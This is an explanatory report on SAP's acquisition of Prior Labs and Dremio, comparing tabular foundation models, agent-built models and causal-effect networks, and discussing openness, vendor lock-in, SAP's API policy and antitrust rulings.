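Fine-tuning adjusts a language model's parameters, so the model can learn from far more rows than fit into one prompt. In *Honest Small Decision Models for Finance*, fine-tuning raised accuracy at predicting market moves from about 30%, which was no better than chance, to 37–38%. The same models improved much more at applying written rules, where accuracy rose from 38–81% to at least 99%.

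TabuLa-8B is a language model fine-tuned on about 3 million tables to make predictions from new ones. Spinaci and colleagues praise its results on tables with very few known rows, but it can use at most 32 known rows at a time, so an employee with 500 paid invoices would have to leave out 468.

A study of earnings forecasts from November 2026 compares a fine-tuned language model with a table model directly. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, used a standard problem from accounting research, predicting how companies' earnings will change in the following year. The study compared three kinds of model:

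- TabFM, Google's table model, which received examples and needed no further training
- an open language model that accounting researchers had recently fine-tuned
- several tree-based models

TabFM was the most accurate model. It was also faster than the language model and needed less computing power, though several of the tree-based models predicted faster than TabFM.

Huang points out another advantage of table models. A language model's training data may include news about a company's 2024 earnings, so asking it to "predict" them could partly test its memory. TabFM was trained on artificial tables, which contain no real results to memorize. If the language model in the study had memorized any earnings, that should have helped it, but it still did worse than TabFM.

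The trees' greater speed hardly matters for predicting annual earnings, because an analyst can wait a few more seconds for a better forecast. It could matter for a bank that has to check each card payment while the customer waits.

Huang's result supports SAP's case for table models, but it comes from a single task, and Huang doubts that any one kind of model will be best everywhere. *EDINET-Bench* (2025), an earlier benchmark of Japanese company reports, also found that many language models had trouble forecasting the next year's earnings. Giving them the text of the reports as well as the figures did not help. A random forest did best at detecting accounting fraud, while the reputation of a company's auditor influenced some language models.

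### An agent that trains its own model

A current agent does not have to predict from the rows itself. If the employee asks which invoices will be late, it can do what a data scientist would do:

1. It queries the company's database for past invoices.
2. It removes columns that the company fills in only after the due date, such as the late fee.
3. It sets aside the most recent invoices for testing.
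4. It writes and runs a program that trains CatBoost on the older invoices.
5. It checks the predictions against what customers did, then saves the model to score new invoices every night.

The language model calculates none of the probabilities, so its weakness with numbers matters much less. It can still make other mistakes, such as leaving the late fee in the data, which would make the prediction model look excellent in testing but fail on new invoices.

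The agent does not need to be especially good at tuning, either, because CatBoost's default settings do almost as well on TabArena as tuned ones.

Agents can also improve on the usual tuning. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026), an agent wrote new options for each part of a model, such as data preparation, without seeing the tables the model would later be used on. Ordinary tuning software then chose among the options for each table. On 45 datasets, this improved the average rank of nearly every kind of model, including trees and table models. The options can be reused for many tables, which spreads out the cost of running the agent.

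Some forecasters expect agents to make large specialized models less important. In *Against Time Series Foundation Models*, shako (2026) draws on experience at the Federal Reserve, Amazon and Stripe to predict that general-purpose agents will search for a suitable statistical model for each problem. The argument is about forecasting series such as monthly sales, but it would also apply to invoices if each company had its own payment pattern.

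### Why an agent might still use a table model

SAP could reply that a table model is faster, cheaper and more consistent than an agent that trains its own model. Speed is the strongest argument when someone has a new question and needs only a few answers. An agent may take several minutes to write and correct a program, while TabPFN can predict from a small table in seconds.

The advantage can disappear when a company makes repeated predictions. *FTFM* (2026) lists timings for a large table of consumer credit records, on which CatBoost took nearly five times as long as TabPFN-3 to prepare but then predicted about 16 times as fast. An agent also has to write the program only once, so its cost per prediction is tiny if the company scores a million invoices.

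Two agents, or the same agent on different days, may choose different columns and get different risk scores for the same customer. A fixed table model avoids some of this variation, but someone still has to choose its columns and example rows. A tree model that an agent has trained and saved also gives the same answer every time for the same input.

Accuracy is another reason to use a table model, though the gains in business tests are modest. *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (2026) estimated how much phone companies would earn by using predictions to decide which customers to try to keep. Estimated earnings were significantly higher with TabPFN-3.5 than with the best tuned trees on two of five datasets, by 1.9% and 7.6%, and not significantly different on the other three. For predicting loan defaults, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*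 (2026) reports scores of 0.764 for TabPFN-3 and 0.750 for CatBoost.

An agent can keep this accuracy by using a table model as a tool. In *TabFM-Auto*, Fu, Su and colleagues (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash prepare data for TabFM, whose parameters stayed fixed. The agents could clean the data, add columns, choose the example rows and adjust the resulting probabilities. They tested each change on rows with known outcomes, trying up to 96 versions or working for up to six hours per dataset.

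The best agent raised TabFM's TabArena rating from 1,785 to 2,013. An agent using Claude Opus 5 beat TabFM used alone in 74% of tests and AutoGluon 1.5 in 91%.

Much of the skill is understanding what the columns mean. One table has columns for sound frequency, air speed and wing dimensions. The agents recognized that the data described airfoil noise and added columns calculated with standard acoustics formulas, which cut TabFM's error by 17%. TabFM does not use column names, so it could not have identified which formulas applied.

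The rating gain may be somewhat smaller in practice because the agents had used some of the rows in the later tests to design their changes. For some tables, the agents also counted how often a value appeared in all the rows, including those they had to predict. A company that scores each invoice as it arrives could not do this because it would not yet have the later invoices.

Fu and colleagues also compared their system with agents that train models from scratch. On eight tabular-data contests from MLE-Bench, a benchmark based on past data-science competitions, TabFM-Auto ranked first overall. Fu and colleagues think the other agents change too much at once. Suppose a new column reduces the error by 0.5%, but retraining the model randomly moves the error up or down by 1%. The change in error then doesn't show whether the column helped, and after 100 attempts the agent may keep the luckiest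 version instead of the best one. TabFM needs no retraining, which removes this source of noise.

This is the best evidence that table models remain useful to agents that can write their own. But it covers only eight contests, and most of the researchers work at Google, which makes TabFM.

SAP's plans also combine the two kinds of model. The company wants to add a conversational interface to Prior Labs' models so that employees can ask questions in ordinary language and try "what-if" scenarios.

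### What owning the model is worth

If agents use table models as tools, SAP needs access to one to offer good predictions, but does not have to own it. Several are available. NVIDIA's Kumo models, which overtook TabPFN-3.5 on TabArena, are fully open. According to *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), the largest also predicts 1.7 times as fast as TabPFN-3.5.

Agents also make it easier to switch table models. Fu and colleagues applied the data preparation that their agents had designed for TabFM to other table models, without any further search, and it raised those models' ratings by 69 to 143 points. A company that had an agent prepare its invoices for TabPFN could therefore probably keep most of that work if it moved to a competitor.

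Free table models limit what SAP can charge for TabPFN. Suppose TabPFN would earn a phone company €200,000 a year more than trees would, and a free table model would earn it €150,000 more. If both cost the same to run, TabPFN is worth only €50,000 a year more to the company than the free model, unless SAP also makes it easier to use or provides better support.

Owning Prior Labs could still save SAP money if Joule agents make very many predictions, since SAP would pay for computing but not for a license. SAP can also have the lab design future models for agents to use, for example by making the models return a warning when a new invoice is unlike any earlier one.

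SAP's knowledge of its customers' tables, which it had before it bought Prior Labs, may be harder to replace than Prior Labs' model. The best agent added 228 points to TabFM's rating, partly by using the meanings of columns, while replacing TabFM with TabPFN-3.5 would have added only about 86 in Prior Labs' ratings. An agent can guess what "chord-length" means, but it may need SAP's Knowledge Graph to interpret a column named ZTERM in a customer's SAP system.

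## Predicting what will happen and knowing why

SAP and Prior Labs describe the table models they offered by December 2026 as tools for prediction, not for estimating what an action would change. A company can use them to find customers who will probably pay late. The models are unreliable for judging whether a payment reminder would help, unless the data meet certain conditions, and someone at the company has to decide whether they do.

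When SAP announced the purchase of Prior Labs, it promised "what-if" scenarios and future models that would help AI agents "infer causality". Hutter and colleagues described such models as a goal they had not yet reached.

### When reminders seem to cause late payment

Suppose a company has 100 risky customers and 100 safe ones, and its staff send most of their reminders to the risky ones.

| | Reminded | Of these, paid late | Not reminded | Of these, paid late |
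| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky customers | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Safe customers | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All customers | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Reminders help in both groups, yet reminded customers are about twice as likely to pay late as the others. This is because 80 of the 100 reminded customers are risky, compared with 20 of the rest. Riskiness is a confounder, meaning it affects both who gets a reminder and who pays late.

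To find out what reminders do, the company has to give the two groups the same weight whether or not it sends reminders:

- Customers who got a reminder: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41% late
- If everyone got a reminder: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5% late
- If nobody got a reminder: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35% late

Reminders therefore cut late payment by 7.5 percentage points. In *Causal Foundation Models*, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) write the chance of an outcome Y after an action as P(Y | do(T = t)), where T is the treatment (the reminder) and "do" means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing it. A predictive model estimates P(Y | T = t), which is the 41%.

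### Switching the reminder column

The simplest way to run a what-if scenario on a predictive model is to change one cell and predict again. For example, a user can take a customer who got no reminder, change the reminder cell from "no" to "yes" and compare the two predictions.

If the table has a column for riskiness, a good model will correctly show that a reminder lowers the risk of late payment from 60% to 50% for a risky customer and from 10% to 5% for a safe one. If that column is missing, the model will show the risk rising from 20% to 41% when a reminder is sent. A manager who believed this would stop sending reminders, and the share of customers who pay late would rise from 30.5% to 35%.

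The 41% is still a good prediction. If staff keep choosing whom to remind as they do now, 41% of reminded customers will pay late, and a treasurer estimating next month's cash should use that number. The number is misleading only when someone uses it to decide whether to send a reminder.

The missing column would not matter if the company had chosen whom to remind at random. Both groups would then contain about the same share of risky customers, and switching the reminder column would show the true fall from 35% to 27.5%.

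A predictive model can give a wrong estimate of a treatment's effect even when the table includes every confounder. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Mourao, Hajage and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated patients based on two real medical datasets. With 1,000 patients, estimating the effect by switching the treatment column in TabPFN version 2 gave an average error of 2.6 percentage points when the true effect was about 6 points, and 3.6 points when it was about 10. With XGBoost, the errors were 0.2 and 1.4 points.

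One known cause of such errors is that a model may give the treatment column little weight if other columns predict the outcome better, which shrinks the estimated effect toward zero. Using TabPFN separately on treated and untreated patients reduced the errors to about 1.2 and 1.1 points.

TabPFN can also help indirectly, by predicting who gets the treatment. In the reminder example, a safe customer has a 20% chance of a reminder, so each reminded safe customer counts as 1/0.2 = 5 customers. Each reminded risky customer counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The 41 late payers then count as 40 × 1.25 + 1 × 5 = 55 out of 200, which is the correct 27.5%. When Mourao and colleagues used TabPFN for this kind of weighting, the errors were 0.3 and 1.6 points. Someone still has to know that the weighting is necessary and which columns to include.

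### Training a network on simulated actions

Researchers have also trained networks to estimate effects directly. Hutter and Hollmann of Prior Labs helped develop one of the first, Do-PFN, together with Schölkopf. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, started from TabPFN's architecture and its method of training on tables from random causal graphs, but changed what the network has to predict:

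1. A program draws a random causal graph with up to ten nodes. One node is a yes-or-no treatment and another is the outcome. The table may leave out some of the others.
2. The program generates a table of up to 2,200 rows in which the treatment depends on its causes, just as staff remind mostly risky customers.
3. It generates more rows, but now sets the treatment itself, regardless of the causes, and calculates the outcome that follows.
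4. The network predicts the outcome from the table in step 2, the other columns of a new row and the treatment that the program chose. Training then works as it does for TabPFN.

TabPFN's training has no equivalent of step 3. Its hidden outcomes come from the same process as the known ones, so the network learns to predict 41% when riskiness is missing. Do-PFN learns from outcomes where the treatment no longer gives any information about the customer.

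Robertson and colleagues proved that, on average over the artificial tables, this training brings the network's probabilities for what happens after an action as close as possible to the true ones. As with TabPFN, the proof does not cover real tables that differ from the artificial ones. Training took two days on a single graphics card.

Step 3 is also why SAP's customer data would be of limited use for training such a model. Real tables contain the outcomes that SAP-RPT learns to predict, but not whether the same customer would have paid on time without the reminder. Stith and colleagues conclude that models of this kind practically need artificial data.

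Do-PFN is also limited to treatments with two options and numerical outcomes. A company could ask how many days sooner a reminder would bring in a payment, but not how large a discount to offer. Stith and colleagues describe a newer model, CCPFN, for treatments that vary in size. *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction* (Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabPFN-CFM, which also accepts a causal graph from users who know one.

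### How well Do-PFN estimates effects

Robertson and colleagues first tested Do-PFN on six kinds of causal graph, with 100 artificial tables for each. In one kind, a visible column affects both treatment and outcome, as riskiness does in the example. In another, part of the cause is hidden.

The paper reports its results as charts of squared error and as rankings. Do-PFN was significantly more accurate than TabPFN version 2 and a random forest at predicting outcomes after an action. It also beat a copy of itself trained on the same graphs without simulated actions, so step 3 improved its predictions. It estimated effects significantly better than common statistical methods and about as well as the best method that was given the true causal graph.

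This test favored Do-PFN because the test tables came from the same kinds of formulas as the training tables. Robertson and colleagues also used two real datasets, one on smartphone sales during shopping events and one on law students' grades. Do-PFN did well on both, but the "true" effects came from a simulation, since nobody can observe them.

Stith and colleagues ran a harder test with data from a classic study of job training and earnings. They kept the real people's characteristics but simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. They also included every confounder in the table. The errors below are for the average effect, as a percentage of its true size.

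| Method | Error, 16,177 people | Error, 2,675 people | Typical time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 2 minutes |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Tuned conventional models, fitted separately to treated and untreated people | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Conventional weighting | 15% | 8% | not reported |

Do-PFN estimated the effect at only about an eighth of its true size. If it underestimated the reminders' effect by the same proportion, it would estimate that they cut late payment by about 0.9 points instead of 7.5, and the company might decide they were not worth sending. Because the model's errors barely varied between tests, Stith and colleagues think it systematically shrinks effects toward zero.

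Do-PFN was at some disadvantage here because its training included tables with hidden confounders, while this test had none. *CausalPFN* reports that its model was trained only on tables without hidden confounders. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalFM, a general recipe for training such models. Stith and colleagues used CausalFM's version for tables without hidden confounders, and it still did worse than Do-PFN.

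CausalPFN did best of the three networks, but its stated uncertainty is unreliable. It gives a range that should contain the true effect 95% of the time. With 1,000 patients, the range contained the true effect only 54% of the time in the first medical simulation by Mourao and colleagues and 68% in the second. With 200 patients, it had done so 76% of the time in the first simulation. More data made the ranges narrower, but the estimates stayed about 3 points off, so the ranges missed the true effect more often. Stith and colleagues note that Mourao and colleagues may not have applied CausalPFN's calibration step, which adjusts the ranges.

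The artificial training tables may be part of the problem. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) examines whether such networks' estimates approach the right answer as data accumulate. According to Stith and colleagues, it found that some networks have a lasting bias, perhaps because confounding was weak in most of their training tables. A network trained on such tables would give estimates too close to the raw comparison, which in the reminder example is 41% against 20%.

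### Two explanations for the same table

Suppose the company never recorded riskiness. Its table shows only that 41 of 100 reminded customers paid late and 20 of the 100 others did. At least two explanations fit:

- Staff remind mostly risky customers, and reminders cut late payment by 7.5 points.
- All customers are equally risky, but reminders annoy them and raise late payment by 21 points.

With ten million customers instead of 200, the company would know the 41% and 20% figures almost exactly, but both explanations would still fit the data equally well. To choose between them, the company has to know how staff decided whom to remind.

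Most methods rely on ignorability, the assumption that the table contains everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. Stith and colleagues call it untestable in practice. A model trained under this assumption, such as CausalPFN, would assign more and more probability to the second explanation as rows were added.

Do-PFN does not assume ignorability, so it can predict a wide range of possible outcomes. Robertson and colleagues found that its uncertainty was about right on artificial tables with a hidden confounder. Whether that holds in a real company would depend on whether hidden confounders are as common and as strong there as in the training tables, which the company cannot tell from its data either.

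Checking two further assumptions requires knowledge of the business. The first is that a reminder to one customer doesn't affect another customer's payment. This could be false if two subsidiaries share an accounts department. The second is that "reminder" means the same thing for every customer. If staff phone risky customers and email safe ones, the table mixes two treatments that may have different effects.

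One remaining condition, which the company can check in its data, is that every kind of customer sometimes gets a reminder and sometimes does not. An AI agent could easily break this condition by reminding every customer with a predicted risk above 30%. The company would know exactly how the agent chose them and could include the risk score in the table, but it would have no customers above 30% without a reminder to compare them with.

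### What SAP's models do

SAP already advertises "What-If Scenarios" on its free test site for SAP-RPT, promising to "simulate changes and predict outcomes instantly", but does not explain there how it calculates the outcomes. In the model card for SAP-RPT-1.5, SAP (2026) describes the model's core capability as prediction from example rows. SAP's product page, which covers versions up to 1.6, likewise lists only the prediction of categories and numbers. The scenarios therefore probably change a cell and predict again, which would have all the problems of the reminder column. The abilities SAP has announced for SAP-RPT-2.0 do not include estimating effects either.

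From version 1.5 on, SAP-RPT can also show which columns and example rows influenced a prediction. In the reminder example, if the data leaves out riskiness, the reminder column would probably score high because it shows whom staff considered risky. A manager could easily take that high score as evidence that reminders cause late payment. SAP's guide for developers warns that the scores show "what the model focused on, not a proven cause of the prediction".

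TabPFN-3.5 is a predictive model too. All seven main benchmarks in Prior Labs' report on it measure prediction, and the report mentions causal inference only as a field where researchers build on table models. SAP lists causal reasoning among its research topics. Do-PFN's developers have made it publicly available, but its results on the job-training data are too weak for a company to rely on.

Reminders cost little to send, so a company can test their effect without a causal model. It can choose at random which customers to remind and compare the share of each group that pays late. With about 1,200 customers, half of them reminded, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the late-payment rate from 35% to 27.5%.

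## Independence, open source and dependence on SAP

Prior Labs was still publishing research and selling licenses under its own name in November 2026, as SAP had promised, but no public document obliges SAP to continue this arrangement. Anyone can download the lab's newest standard models, but companies need a paid license to use them for business. No single company controls Dremio's file format and catalog, so they are more open than those models. Customers depend on SAP mainly for the business definitions and access rules they build on top, and for permission to move data out of SAP's programs in bulk.

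### What "independent" means for Prior Labs

A lab can be independent of its owner in several ways, and the promises are firmer for some than for others.

| Kind of independence | The promise | The record since July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate legal entity | Yes | Prior Labs GmbH still issues the software |
| Control of research | Own leadership and research agenda | No public sign of interference |
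| Freedom to publish | Yes | A technical report on TabPFN-3.5 in September |
| Freedom to sell to SAP's rivals | Only that existing customer relationships continue | Prior Labs still sells licenses directly |

Most of the detail about Prior Labs' independence comes from the lab itself. When the deal closed, Prior Labs (2026) announced that it would keep its brand, leadership, research agenda and customers. SAP promised only that the lab would "continue to operate as an independent entity".

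Being a separate legal entity protects Prior Labs least, because it is a GmbH (a German limited company), and German law lets a GmbH's owners give its managers binding instructions. SAP could therefore redirect the research or stop a publication without dissolving the company. The promise about customers is also narrow. Companies can get TabPFN-3 outside SAP through the AWS marketplace, but SAP has not said that Prior Labs may license future models to a direct competitor such as Oracle.

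To end an EU antitrust investigation, SAP accepted commitments in the same month on how it maintains ERP software that customers run on their own machines. SAP (2026) lists a waiver of the fee for customers who return to its maintenance service, among other changes. The commitments last ten years and apply worldwide. The European Commission can fine SAP if it breaks them, whereas no authority can fine it for breaking its promises to Prior Labs.

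However, the researchers can leave, which probably protects the lab better than its legal form does. SAP bought the lab largely for its team, and Google or NVIDIA could hire its members, so SAP has good reason to keep them happy as long as it needs them. Prior Labs' September report showed TabPFN-3.5 beating SAP's own ConTextTab, a mildly encouraging sign of independence.

Hutter and colleagues say they are building "a frontier lab in Europe". The term usually refers to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the most capable general-purpose models. TabPFN-3.5 only makes predictions from tables, and the largest open language models have thousands of times as many parameters. The description is fair if it refers to table prediction, where Prior Labs was at or near the top throughout 2026. Prior Labs also wrote that the purchase "establishes" it as one of Europe's pre-eminent AI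 labs, but its reputation came from research the team did before SAP bought it.

### Which models are open, and for what

"Open" can mean that people can read the code, download the model's weights (its trained parameters), use it commercially without paying, or rely on a standard that no single company controls.

| | Readable code | Downloadable weights | Free commercial use | No single company in control |
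| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN version 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with attribution | No |
| TabPFN versions 2.5, 2.6, 3 and 3.5 | Yes | Yes, after accepting a license | No | No |
| TabPFN Plus models and Thinking mode | No | No | No | No |
| SAP-RPT, research version | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SAP-RPT, commercial versions | No | No | No | No |
| Iceberg, Polaris and Arrow | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |

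For TabPFN, "readable code" means the program that runs the model. Without the secret table generator, outsiders cannot retrain the model from scratch.

Prior Labs introduced the restriction on commercial use with version 2.5, six months before the deal, so SAP did not cause it. Version 2, meant for tables of up to 10,000 rows, is the newest version that companies can use commercially for free.

Prior Labs calls its free option a "non-commercial, open-source license" on its pricing page, *Start for free, anywhere*. A license that excludes business use is not open source by the usual definition, which comes from the Open Source Initiative.

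The restriction covers more than running the model in a product. Suppose an analyst downloads TabPFN-3.5 and tests it on last year's invoices. According to Prior Labs, the free license allows this as exploration, but the company needs a commercial license if it wants to:

- use the predictions to decide which customers to call
- compare TabPFN with a competitor's model in order to choose which to buy
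- train its own commercial model on TabPFN's predictions

The second item is inconvenient for companies that want to test several models on their own data before buying, because they have to talk to Prior Labs' sales team first. NVIDIA's Kumo models are easier to try because they are fully open.

The paid Plus models process text better. The online version of TabPFN-3.5 Plus accepts up to 50 million tokens of text per dataset and 2,500 characters per cell. Companies can use Plus through Prior Labs' online service or in their own private cloud, but they cannot freely download the weights. Prior Labs also limits its software for distilling TabPFN into a smaller model to Enterprise Edition customers.

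Since SAP took over, Prior Labs has made some things more open and one thing less so:

- It moved the code to the standard Apache 2.0 license with version 9.0.0 of its software package. Prior Labs had previously used its own variant, which added an attribution requirement. The change came after late August, when Prior Labs' *TabPFN v8.5.0* was new.
- TabPFN-3 could process text only in its Plus version, but the downloadable TabPFN-3.5 can do so too.
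- In November, it introduced a plan that gives academic researchers more computing power, according to Prior Labs' *Changelog*.
- Companies could run Thinking mode for TabPFN-3 in their own private cloud, but Prior Labs does not list that option for TabPFN-3.5.

SAP cannot take back code that Prior Labs has already released under Apache 2.0, because that license is irrevocable, but it could keep the next model private. "Our models stay open" has so far been true for people who want to study the models, but most SAP customers want to use them for business.

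### Who controls Iceberg, Polaris and Arrow

Iceberg, Polaris and Arrow belong to the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit that also owns the projects' names. A committee of volunteers runs each project. Members take part as individuals, even if their employers pay them for the work, and keep their seats when they change jobs. If SAP wanted a change in Iceberg that helped only its own products, its employees would have to persuade members who work for competitors.

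SAP therefore bought influence over these projects but not control. BARC notes that Dremio has held stewardship roles in all three. It also reports that Herzig and Irfan Khan, who heads SAP's data and analytics products, told journalists that both acquired companies would keep their open-source commitments.

SAP could let that commitment lapse by assigning Dremio's engineers to Business Data Cloud, without changing a license. The projects would survive, since many other companies rely on Iceberg, but Polaris is younger and could be harmed more. Each project's change history is public, so outsiders can count how many changes Dremio's engineers contribute each month.

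### What a customer would have to rebuild

Forrester's main objection to the two deals is that customers can become locked in even if their files are in an open format. When a company combines all its data in Business Data Cloud, SAP's platform increasingly holds the definitions of its business terms, the record of where each figure came from and the rules on who may see it. Forrester expects this to give SAP more power over prices. It adds that Dremio customers who don't use SAP lose a neutral supplier.

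BARC replies that open standards reduce lock-in, because customers invest in technology that the whole industry uses. A company that leaves a closed warehouse has to export and convert every table, while Iceberg files can stay where they are.

Both arguments can be right, since they concern different parts of the system. How much each part matters would become clear if a company moved a working setup to another engine and measured the cost. Suppose it has 2,000 Iceberg tables, 400 views that define terms such as net revenue, and 150 access rules. It could run the test like this:

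1. Register the tables in a copy of Polaris that the company runs itself, and connect another engine, such as Trino.
2. Rebuild the views and access rules there.
3. Repeat last month's reports and agent tasks on both systems and compare the answers.
4. Check that people who may not see salaries still can't.

The first step might take a few days because the formats are open. If each view and rule takes three hours to translate and check, the second step takes 1,650 hours, or about a year's work for one engineer. AI coding agents can now do much of this translation, which should make it cheaper, but someone still has to confirm that "net revenue" means the same thing on both systems.

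The cost of moving matters even to companies that never leave SAP. If moving costs €1 million and a company plans five years ahead, SAP can charge up to €200,000 a year more than a competitor before moving pays off. Neither Forrester nor BARC reports a test of this kind, so the size of the lock-in can only be guessed.

Just finding everything that has to move could be difficult. BARC counts at least six places where SAP keeps business definitions, including its data products, the Knowledge Graph, two older data platforms and now Polaris. Forrester advises companies to decide explicitly which source is authoritative, and to avoid accidentally putting definitions, access rules and agents' behavior into one proprietary system. A company could, for example, keep its definitions in its own plain files and load them into SAP's platform.

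### SAP's rules on outside access

Customers also need a way to get data out of SAP's programs. On April 27, 2026, a week before it announced the two purchases, SAP published new rules for its APIs, the interfaces other programs use to request data or actions.

Under this API Policy, customers may use published APIs for their documented purposes. Outside AI agents that plan and carry out their own series of requests, and anyone who extracts data on a large scale, must use a route that SAP has endorsed. Companies have used one interface, ODP-RFC, to copy SAP data in bulk to other vendors' systems, but SAP now prohibits this. SAP planned to ship a software patch on June 9 that blocks such copying, and customers can suspend the block until December 31, 2026.

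SAP (2026) justifies the policy by saying that automated traffic is growing rapidly and that its transactional interfaces were not built to handle it. SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, said SAP has to slow down an API when it receives millions of requests, according to ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access*. The problem is real, but limiting the rate of requests would solve it without restricting which kinds of program may send them.

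Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) objects that the endorsed routes run through SAP products that measure usage, and that SAP had not published its 2027 prices for them. SAP made its agent-building tool free until the end of 2026, which Forrester sees as a way to draw customers in before charging them. SAP had not defined "large-scale", so a retailer copying 300,000 changed invoices every night could not tell whether it needed an endorsed route. In *New SAP API Policy*, the German-speaking SAP user group DSAG also called the contract terms unclear and said this was unacceptable.

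Forrester overstates some of the effects. It warned that a manufacturer copying SAP data to Microsoft's platform through ODP-RFC would lose that connection on June 9. But SAP told affected customers to plan a replacement before installing the patch, and offered the temporary suspension. Forrester also wrote that outside agents can reach SAP data only through a Joule agent. But SAP's guidance includes a route through the MCP standard, and SAP says customers can use any company's AI platform if it connects in an endorsed way.

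Other software companies restrict agents too. CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* reports that Salesforce charges per conversation for its agents and has stopped some outside AI tools from indexing Slack messages, while Microsoft controls the gateway but lets customers build agents with any software.

The policy affects what Dremio can do for customers. Dremio makes it easier to bring outside data to SAP's agents, but BARC doubts that it will make SAP's data easier to query from outside. The sharing connections to Databricks, Snowflake and BigQuery allow outside queries, but only for the data products and partners that SAP has chosen.

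### The dispute with Celonis

Celonis, a Munich company, sells process-mining software, which uses time-stamped records to reconstruct how work such as paying an invoice is actually done. Celonis needs large amounts of data from its customers' SAP systems. SAP owns a competitor, Signavio.

Celonis sued SAP in California in March 2025, alleging that SAP blocked access to data to give Signavio an unfair advantage. The judge dismissed the antitrust claims in July but let Celonis revise them, and on October 27 allowed most of the case to proceed. *Cracks in the Data Door*, by Albertson, Ensign and Ostrau, explains that Celonis can now argue that SAP monopolized a separate market for access to the data in its systems. A company might break US law in such a market by limiting the practical ways to extract data while using prices or bundles to favor its own product.

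On a motion to dismiss, a judge asks only whether the claims would be valid if the allegations were true, so the ruling established no facts. A jury will decide the case unless the companies settle, according to PEX Network's *Judge denies most of SAP’s motion to dismiss Celonis’s antitrust claims*. Until then, SAP has agreed not to interfere with Celonis' extraction software or charge customers extra for using it, according to Techzine.

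SAP did better in Germany, where Celonis had complained to the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. On July 30, 2026, the authority closed its preliminary inquiry after finding no evidence that SAP unlawfully restricts rivals' access to customer data. SAP's *Statement on the Decision of the German Federal Cartel Office* adds that the authority believes customers have enough permissible ways to extract their data and can license process mining without Signavio.

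This decision is stronger evidence for SAP than the American ruling is against it, because the authority examined what SAP does. But the authority only declined to open formal proceedings, and *SAP sees German watchdog drop probe into data-access terms* (Crofts, 2026) reports that it will keep monitoring the market. SAP's 2027 prices could change this assessment.

### What the EU Data Act requires

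The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to leave their provider. As adopted in 2023, it limits the notice period to two months and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. They may still charge a customer who uses two providers' services side by side for data transfers, but only at cost. That could limit part of the 2027 pricing that worries Forrester, though probably not what SAP charges for running agents.

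The Act would help more with the cheap part of moving to another engine than with the expensive part. A provider of business software has to hand over the customer's data in a common machine-readable format. This includes metadata generated by the customer's use, so it probably covers definitions the customer wrote. The provider does not have to hand over its trade secrets or intellectual property, which probably include much of what SAP put into the Knowledge Graph. SAP also does not have to make the views and agents work on a competitor's platform.

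SAP has lobbied on the German law that puts the Act into effect. According to Lobbyregister's *Data Act Durchführungsgesetz* (2026), the company wanted the law to follow the EU text exactly and not to divide supervision among several authorities.

### Why Germany cleared the deals quickly

The Bundeskartellamt approved both purchases in its first phase of review, which lasts at most a month. It announced the approvals on July 8, two days after SAP completed the Dremio deal, so it must have cleared that deal earlier. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said SAP was adding to its position in data management and AI agents, where it competes with several larger providers, according to MLex's *SAP wins German approval to take over Dremio, Prior Labs* (2026).

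The authority had to decide whether the purchases would significantly impede competition. Databricks, Snowflake, Google and Microsoft sell data platforms, and Google and NVIDIA make table models about as accurate as TabPFN. A customer who dislikes what SAP does with Dremio or Prior Labs can buy something similar elsewhere. The authority did not have to decide whether SAP would keep its promises of openness and independence, and German law does not let it attach conditions to a first-phase approval.

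The authority had looked more closely at access when SAP bought WalkMe, an Israeli company, in 2024. WalkMe's software sits on top of other programs and shows employees what to enter where. In Bundeskartellamt's *SAP can acquire WalkMe* (2024), the authority considered WalkMe a leading provider, so it could not rely on larger competitors as it did in 2026. It gave other reasons:

- The market was growing, and WalkMe would still face competition.
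- SAP would promote WalkMe to its customers, but competitors would still have technical access to them.
- If WalkMe concentrated on SAP's programs, neutral vendors would have new opportunities.

The argument about neutral vendors also applies well to Dremio. Companies that use little SAP software may now prefer an independent query engine, such as one from Starburst.

The argument about technical access applies less well to Dremio. Software like WalkMe usually runs as a browser extension, so a competitor can offer it without connecting to SAP's databases. But a competitor of Dremio needs the invoices themselves, and the API Policy determines how it can get them in bulk. The authority cleared the two deals three weeks before it closed its inquiry into SAP's data access.
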